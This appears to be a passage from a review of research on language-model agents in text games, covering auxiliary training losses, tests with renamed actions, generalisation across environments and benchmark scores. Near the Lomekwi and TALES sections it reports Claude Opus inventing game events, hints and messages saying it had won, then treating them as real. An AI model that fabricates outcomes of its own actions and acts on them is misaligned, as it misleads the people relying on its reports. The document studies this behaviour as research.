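Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, added an inverse dynamics loss and a state prediction loss to ordinary training on rewards. State prediction has the model write out the next observation, given the current one and the action. Unlike the INV-DY agent, theirs receives no bonus for wrong predictions, and it picks the action from a shuffled list of admissible ones rather than from the whole vocabulary.

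The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The reward training used either GRPO, which makes the actions in an attempt more likely if it did better than other attempts at the same task, or GiGPO, which assigns credit more finely, to individual steps. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Added to the reward training | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
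|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| State prediction only | 73.5% | 89.3% | 64.5% | 71.4% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 71.9% | 86.3% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| Both | 77.4% | 91.8% | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| Both, at constant weight | 74.2% | 88.5% | 62.8% | 71.1% |

On WebShop, inverse dynamics alone produced most of the improvement. On ALFWorld, which is more like *Zork I*, it produced none by itself, though it seemed to help when combined with state prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's observations reveal the action. For example, "go to sidetable 1" produces the observation "You arrive at sidetable 1." A model can name that action by copying from the observation, much as INV-DY can often find its command in the text *Zork I* returns. Web pages are noisier, so the model has to identify which change the action caused.

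The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs. With GRPO on ALFWorld, the 4.6 percentage point gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of either score over three runs. The 10.2 point gain on WebShop is more convincing. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains range from 1.1 to 3.7 points.

The last row of the table is relevant to INV-DY. Wang and colleagues normally reduce the weight of both extra losses to zero during training, and scores were 3 to 4 points lower when they kept it constant. They argue that the extra tasks eventually interfere with learning to earn the reward. Yao and colleagues kept both of their extra losses at full weight, which may partly explain why INV-DY finds good routes without settling on them. However, neither they nor Tuyls and colleagues report trying a declining weight.

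Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on ALFWorld tasks with new room layouts and unseen object types. The models trained with both losses scored between 2.5 and 3.7 points higher than those trained on rewards alone. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the models learned how the environment works rather than overfitting to particular tasks.

The extra losses raised scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks by similar amounts. Without them, the smaller model trained with GRPO succeeded on 72.8% of familiar tasks (the standard test) and 61.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 77.4% and 64.4% with them. In three of the four comparisons, the drop from familiar to unfamiliar tasks was slightly larger with the losses. If the losses worked mainly by preventing overfitting, the drop should have shrunk.

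### Using the next observation as a guide

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act First, Reason Later*, use inverse dynamics to choose actions during training instead of as a loss. They train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student plays a task, and the teacher scores each word of the student's responses. This is slow because the student normally writes out its reasoning before every action, and in one of their measurements that reasoning took up 81% to 95% of each turn.

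The researchers therefore have the student act immediately and write its reasoning in parallel. To keep its play from deteriorating, they show it the next observation from a stored, high-quality attempt at the same task and ask which action would lead there. The student continues without this help once the result no longer matches the stored attempt, and it gets none during evaluation.

The largest speed-up was on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, where training ran 4.9 times as fast as standard training. The success rate, averaged over three student sizes, was 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for standard training and 19.6% for a version that acted immediately without seeing the next observation. Removing the next observation lowered the average from 76.2% to 58.9% on ALFWorld and from 39.8% to 38.8% on WebShop.

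Zheng and colleagues also tried replaying the stored actions during training without training the student to infer anything. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 75.9%, almost the same as with inverse dynamics, so the agent seems to have gained mostly from reaching useful situations, as with XTX. On ScienceWorld, replay did worse than inverse dynamics, at 18.5%. They suggest that the student benefits there from learning to handle situations after it leaves the stored route.

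For all these scores, the researchers trained one model per setting and evaluated it three times. The standard deviations therefore leave out the variation between training runs, and a difference of two or three points on ScienceWorld may disappear if the models are retrained.

### Predicting what happens next

Forward prediction can demand too much of a model, which has to predict every detail of the next observation, including the exact wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) relaxes the demand for exact wording. A language model reasons about an action and writes the observation it expects. A separate pretrained model then turns the expected and the real observation into vectors, $\hat{e}$ and $e$, and the reward is

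$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1-\cos(\hat{e}, e) < \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. A good paraphrase therefore earns as much as a word-for-word match. This builds similarity of meaning into the training signal, whereas INV-DY's decoder has to produce the exact words of the command.

On ALFWorld, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 13.0% of tasks before this training and 32.6% after it, though it was never rewarded for completing a task. A control model rewarded only for answering in the right format completed 15.1%. Training the model to reproduce the next observation word for word lowered its success rate to 2.8%.

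The benefit of forward prediction remained after ordinary reward training. On familiar tasks, the model reached 81.0% with reward training alone and 87.9% when forward prediction came first. Unlike the losses of Wang and colleagues, forward prediction helped more on unfamiliar tasks, where it raised the result from 79.2% to 90.1%.

The researchers also tested how the training affected the model's other knowledge, which is a more direct test for semantic degeneration than any game score. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.3% to 74.9% after forward prediction with the similarity reward, and to 67.2% after word-for-word training. Tests of mathematics, science and programming showed the same pattern. These tests measure knowledge the model already had, so they can show that a training method preserved meaning, but not that the agent used it in the game.

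A reward for similar meaning may overlook missing details. In customer-service tasks, where the environment often returns structured data, counting overlapping words worked better than comparing vectors for judging tool responses. The researchers suspect that the vectors are less sensitive to missing entries. Two inventories in *Zork I* that differ only in the lantern could cause the same problem, since their vectors may be very similar.

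*ECHO* (2026) measures how well agents predict unfamiliar data. Its agents work in a computer terminal, and during reward training they also learn to predict the terminal's output word for word. The researchers tested them on recorded sessions from a stronger model. The extra task sharply reduced prediction error on these sessions, while training on rewards alone barely changed it. An agent can thus get better at earning rewards without getting much better at predicting what its commands do. The 2021 paper doesn't report such a measurement for INV-DY. Even this measurement leaves some doubt about whether an agent uses meaning, because it can predict a good deal of a terminal's output by copying words from the command.

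## The same test applied to language-model agents

HASH received codes from its first move and had 800,000 commands in which to learn the value of each one. A language model has already learned what "lantern" and "open" mean from ordinary text, and researchers change the words only when they test it. The 2021 experiment tested whether an agent could learn to score without meaning. Changing the words for a language model tests whether it relies on the meanings it has learned or on exact strings from its training.

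A synonym changes the string but keeps the meaning, so a lower score suggests that the model had memorised strings. A lower score with a meaningless symbol is harder to interpret, because the symbol also removes meaning that the model may have been using properly. Either change could also lower the score just by being unfamiliar, so the test needs a comparison with a model that had no chance to memorise the original names.

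### New names for old actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built DRRN-LoG, created a test of this kind called PIPE in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a weaker model learns to imitate recordings of a strong model playing a set of tasks. Unlike DRRN's training, this uses no reward, but it can also teach an agent to repeat what worked in one environment.

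Each environment gives the agent a list of actions, with a name and a description for each. PIPE changes only the names. One version replaces them with synonyms, so that "click" becomes "press" in the online shop WebShop, and "go to" becomes "navigate to" in the household simulation ALFWorld. The other version replaces them with meaningless symbols. The descriptions, tasks and observations stay the same, so an agent that reads the list still has all the information it needs to do the tasks.

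The researchers ran the test in 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. Both collections include versions of WebShop and ALFWorld. The table gives scores on AgentBench's WebShop. Unlike the GPT models, the first four models had learned from recorded play in AgentBench environments.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
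| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

The synonym column provides the strongest evidence. "Press" is an easy substitute for "click", and none of the GPT models had much trouble with the new names, but the best imitator lost more than 90% of its score. The symbol column is weaker evidence, because GPT-5-mini's score also collapsed there, even though it had not trained on the old names.

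WebShop is the extreme case. On AgentBench's database tasks, AgentLM-14b scored 38 under all three sets of names, though the 70b version's score fell from 42 to 2 when synonyms were used. Agent-FLAN was designed to prevent overfitting to a format, and its scores often changed less than AgentLM's. But under the original names it scored only 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on a knowledge-graph task, so those scores had little or no room to fall.

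The GPT models differ from AgentLM in much more than their training on these tasks. The AgentGym experiments isolate the effect of training better, because the researchers fine-tuned four models and tested each before and after. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. SciWorld is the science simulation ScienceWorld, and Maze is a navigation game.

| Environment | Before: original | Before: synonyms | Before: symbols | After: original | After: synonyms | After: symbols |
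|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46 | 47 | 52 | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Maze | 80 | 64 | 72 | 16 | 28 | 24 |

On ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the score by 5 points under the old names and lowered it by 10.5 and 14.5 points under the new ones. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance, but the larger loss probably isn't. The model could handle "navigate to" before fine-tuning, but handled it worse after learning to imitate recordings that used "go to".

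On SciWorld the model gained 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols, so it learned something useful about the tasks as well as the names. On WebShop it kept nearly the whole gain when the names changed, which is hard to reconcile with AgentLM's collapse on the same benchmark. Gu, Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of training inherently produces shortcuts, but the WebShop result suggests that the shortcuts can be very small.

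The fall in Maze is a different problem that PIPE can't explain, because the model did far worse even with the original names. There were only 25 Maze tasks, but the larger Qwen3-14B also fell from 100 to 32.

### A preference for familiar names

In the transcripts, an ALFWorld agent issues "go to desk 1", and the environment replies that the action is invalid and that the agent should use "navigate to". The agent then issues "go to drawer 1". A model this large was surely trained on ordinary text that contains both phrases many times. The failure therefore need not be semantic degeneration, in which fine-tuning damages the relations between words. The model may still represent the two phrases as similar but type "go to" because it learned to do so from the recordings.

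To measure that habit, the researchers offered both names at once, with either one working, and counted how often the agent used each. If it used the original names $n_{ori}^{(k)}$ times and the synonyms $n_{syn}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$, its interface reliance over $K$ tasks is

$$IR = \exp\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{ori}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{syn}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right),$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the main results. Suppose an agent uses "go to" nine times and "navigate to" never in one task, and each of them four times in another. The two ratios are $10/1 = 10$ and $5/5 = 1$, and their geometric mean is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The constant $\alpha$ prevents a division by zero in the first task. Because models may favour whichever name comes first in the prompt, the researchers ran every task with both orders and averaged the counts.

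A value of 1 means no preference. On AgentBench's ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM had a value of 15.5 and the largest 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's value from 0.53 to 2.65.

On WebShop, however, the middle-sized AgentLM's value was exactly 1.00, although its score there had collapsed when the old names disappeared. An agent may use both names freely when the familiar ones are in the prompt, but fail without them. The formula also gives 1 if the agent makes no valid calls of either kind. A high interface reliance is a useful warning, but a low value doesn't rule out a collapse.

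Gu, Li and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have many actions to learn from few examples. Performance fell a lot for agents trained on SciWorld and ALFWorld, which have many actions, but only a little for those trained on database querying in AgentGym, which has a single action format and plenty of recordings. The researchers therefore recommend splitting long recordings into simpler ones that each teach one tool, though they haven't tested this.

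More training doesn't always make the habit worse. Over eight passes of training on AgentLM's recordings, Qwen3-8B's score on the AgentBench database tasks at first rose under the old names and fell under the new ones, but the score under the new names later recovered. The ordinary score alone would not have revealed the fall or the recovery.

### Scrambled names with the rules in view

PIPE leaves most of the text intact, but Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, renamed almost everything. In general game playing, a program receives a game's complete rules in a logical language, including the starting position, the legal moves and the effect of each move. The researchers gave four language models the rules of 35 games, from checkers to *Pac-Man*, and a sequence of five moves, and asked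 them to write out the resulting state as a list of facts.

In the scrambled versions, only the keywords of the logical language kept their names. The other names became numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of five to eight characters.

The researchers measured the overlap between the correct facts $Y$ and the model's facts $Y'$, $|Y\cap Y'|/|Y\cup Y'|$, and the share of answers that match exactly. If a state has 50 facts and a model gets 49 right and one wrong, the overlap is $49/51 \approx 0.96$, but the answer isn't an exact match. Each cell below gives the average overlap, then the share of exact matches.

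| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 / 73% | 0.82 / 58% | 0.85 / 52% | 0.90 / 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 / 59% | 0.78 / 43% | 0.77 / 31% | 0.82 / 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.69 / 39% | 0.30 / 8% | 0.24 / 1% | 0.35 / 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 / 13% | 0.29 / 1% | 0.26 / 0% | 0.34 / 6% |

Świechowski and colleagues' description of the loss as mild is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap, which even rose slightly with random strings. But Gemini's exact matches fell by 9 to 21 percentage points, and GPT-OSS lost most of its exact matches under every scheme. Stronger models evidently depend less on familiar names when they have the rules, but they still make more mistakes without those names.

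Placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9 percentage points after one move and by 18 after ten. The researchers suggest that models lose track of meaningless symbols over long sequences. A slightly higher error rate at every move would also widen the gap. For example, a model that gets 98% of moves right completes ten without error 82% of the time, while one that gets 96% right does so 66% of the time.

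Dictionary words produced the fewest exact matches for all four models. An unrelated word may be worse than no word, because its meaning conflicts with the rules. The original names can also mislead the models. The written rules of *Farmers*, a trading game, omit the sensible restriction that a player who acquires one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold. The Gemini models applied this restriction anyway, so their answers were sensible but wrong.

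### Invented names with the rules hidden

In *Hero's Journey*, a set of text-game tasks by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), the agent never sees the rules, just like a player of *Zork I*. In a typical task, it has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon, which a hidden rule determines from the guardian's class and role. For example, a ranger might require a colossal weapon and a berserker a grey one, so a ranger who is also a berserker requires a colossal grey weapon. The agent can work out the rule from accounts of earlier attempts, but these are mixed with four accounts that follow no pattern.

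An agent could also succeed by trying every weapon, so the score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency term. If there are $n$ possibilities and the agent succeeds on attempt $t$, its efficiency is

$$\frac{n/t-1}{n-1}.$$

With five possibilities, success on the first attempt counts as 1, on the second as 0.375 and on the fifth as 0.

The researchers compared ordinary names with invented ones such as "krev_A". GPT-5.4-mini scored almost the same with both. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.126 higher with invented names on the tasks about choosing an item, and about the same with both on the tasks about finding the right procedure. The researchers call this advantage small, but it is more than a third of the model's average main score on the item tasks, which was about 0.32.

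The design of the tasks explains much of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that language models can do without ordinary meanings. Zheng, Misra and colleagues deliberately chose rules with no basis in the real world, so a large guardian may require a small weapon. Knowing what "colossal" means is then useless for finding the rule, and a model that expects large weapons to defeat large guardians will go wrong. In *Zork I*, the rules mostly follow the ordinary meanings of the words, so a lantern gives light and a sword is useful against a troll.

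### When the codes themselves cause trouble

The choice of code matters for a language model in a way it didn't for HASH, because the model has to read a made-up name token by token and later write it correctly. DRRN's small network receives a hash code as a single vector, and the agent never has to write it out.

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, found this while designing a game about discovering tools. The player has to open about ten locked doors with a limited number of actions. Searching a door yields a random key and a shard, and combining the right two kinds of shard makes a machine that produces any key. To stop models from guessing this from other games, the researchers replaced the words for doors, keys, shards and the machine. They tested Claude Opus on three kinds of label, with 40 games each.

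| Labels | Example | Games solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense | "mifkand" | 24 of 40 | the model invented rules and events |
| Random strings | "5GOSZE6r" | 0 of 40 | it lost track of what it was holding |
| Single letters | "k" | 26 of 40 | neither problem |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the model made up game content to match, including a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault, and messages saying it had won. It still solved almost as many games as with single letters, often by searching doors until it had all the keys.

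The labels may not be the only cause. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar habit in Claude Opus 4.8, the version of Opus that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues list among their models. When it played ordinary text games by typing commands, it often also wrote the game's replies, including invented endings, and then treated them as real. This happened in 478 of the 1,100 responses that the researchers checked. The single letters seem to have suppressed the habit, but another model might have reacted less strongly to the nonsense words.

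Random strings were the worst labels in *Lomekwi* but the best scrambled names for Gemini 2.5 Pro in general game playing, perhaps because the tasks differed. Gemini wrote one answer with all the names available to it, and distinct strings are harder to mix up than "term17" and "term71". Claude Opus had to keep using its strings over dozens of turns, and a single wrong character could waste an action. The experiments also used different models, so the difference in tasks is only a likely explanation.

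*Lomekwi* has no version with the ordinary words "key" and "machine", so it can't show how much the model would have gained from them. None of these tests covers the situation in *Zork I*, where the rules are hidden and the ordinary meanings of words help a player guess them. One could replace each noun in a human-written game with the same made-up word throughout and have a language model play both versions. This change makes no difference to DRRN, but a language model that uses what it knows about lanterns should need more moves to find out what a lantern is for when the game calls it a "blick".

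### Training in one world and playing in another

Renaming changes the surface of an environment but not its tasks. Moving the agent to a different environment is a harsher test because it changes both. Two studies in 2026 ran this second test on language models trained by reinforcement learning, with different results.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 and five environments. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes, as in *Minecraft*) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). They trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

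| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The smaller model gained an average of 51 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.3 in the others, and the larger model gained 41 and 3.4. Skills carried over well within an environment. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Some skills also carried over between environments. After training on SearchQA, the larger model's WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1, and Xi and colleagues found that it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

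In the worst case, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. This is plausible, since DRRN depends completely on Jericho's list. But the list can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model had the same list in training and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

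Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses where Xi and colleagues had found small gains. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments, including a text version of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. The table gives success rates, with the starting model in the top row.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | *Sokoban* | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
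| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| *Sokoban* | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All twelve scores in unfamiliar environments are below the starting model's, by 4.4 percentage points on average. Different starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues started with a general-purpose model, which could improve in every environment by learning to take turns and issue commands in the right format. Liu and colleagues started with a model they had already trained on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, because without that training it scored almost nothing on some of them. Their model could therefore lose skills it had learned for those environments.

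Sharing vocabulary with the test environment didn't help much. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet the model scored 10.0% on SciWorld after training in ALFWorld and 13.0% after training in *Sokoban*. Liu and colleagues suggest that long observations and long plans make a training environment more useful, though they compared only four environments.

They then tested part of this idea by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to about half of the training episodes. The success rate of the model trained on WebShop rose from 17.0% to 25.8% on ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% on *Sokoban* and from 13.8% to 15.5% on SciWorld. Gains were smaller after training in ALFWorld or *Sokoban*. The researchers credit the richer observations, but the added text also means that the same situation is rarely described the same way twice. HASH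 would receive a new code each time, so an agent trained this way would have to find what the texts have in common.

Reasoning before each action also seemed to help models in new environments. A model trained in ALFWorld without written reasoning scored 1.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% for one that reasoned. Models trained with and without reasoning scored about the same in several of their training environments, so testing only there could easily miss the difference. But the researchers also turned off reasoning when testing the models trained without it, and they don't report how the starting model performs without reasoning, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with training.

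### Current scores and remembered walkthroughs

The strongest models now play the human-written games far better than any agent of 2021. TALES contains 122 text-game tasks, 54 of them Jericho games. The models get a short instruction to aim for the highest score and must write their own commands without a list of valid actions. Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the Jericho games five times each, with up to 500 steps per game. The table gives their average normalised scores.

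| Player | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |

DRRN averaged 10.7% in 2019, on a smaller set of Jericho games and when given the list of valid actions. On generated games, the best models score close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 100% on TextWorld and ALFWorld and 95% on ScienceWorld.

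Help like Jericho's still makes a large difference to weaker models. Qwen3-8B scored 18% on TextWorld with the plain instruction and 39% with a prompt that listed the admissible actions. Unless researchers report the prompt, published scores for language models in text games are therefore as hard to compare as those of DRRN and its rivals.

The high Jericho scores are also weak evidence of how well a model can work out a new game. People have been writing walkthroughs of these games for decades, and models have been trained on them. A summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on the first step of *Zork I* includes the words "I know the classic walkthrough". GPT-6 Astra can therefore start its first game with a route already memorised, while DRRN had to play a game thousands of times to memorise one.

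Replaying the commands from a remembered walkthrough is not enough, because a fight can go badly or the thief in *Zork I* can take something the player needs. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier models also started on remembered routes but fell into unproductive loops after the first death or surprise. GPT-6 Astra recovers and continues to the end. To do so, it has to recognise from the text where it is in the game and what has changed, which HASH could do only for texts it had already seen.

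GPT-6 Astra leads without making far fewer basic mistakes than other models. Cui and colleagues counted how often each model repeated a failed command or referred to something that wasn't there. In the first 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 of these mistakes per Jericho game, compared with 7.7 to 11.6 for ten other leading models. Even with a walkthrough to remember, none of its five runs reached the maximum score in 29 of the 54 games. In 21 of those 29, a walkthrough reaches the maximum within 500 steps.

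Nobody has measured how much of the 66.9% comes from memory. Renaming the objects in *Zork I* would make the walkthrough harder to use, but it would also remove the words' ordinary meanings, so a lower score could result from either change. A model might also recognise the white house and the mailbox even if they were renamed. Cui and colleagues recommend testing models on newly written games, which would have no walkthrough to remember and would keep the words' ordinary meanings.
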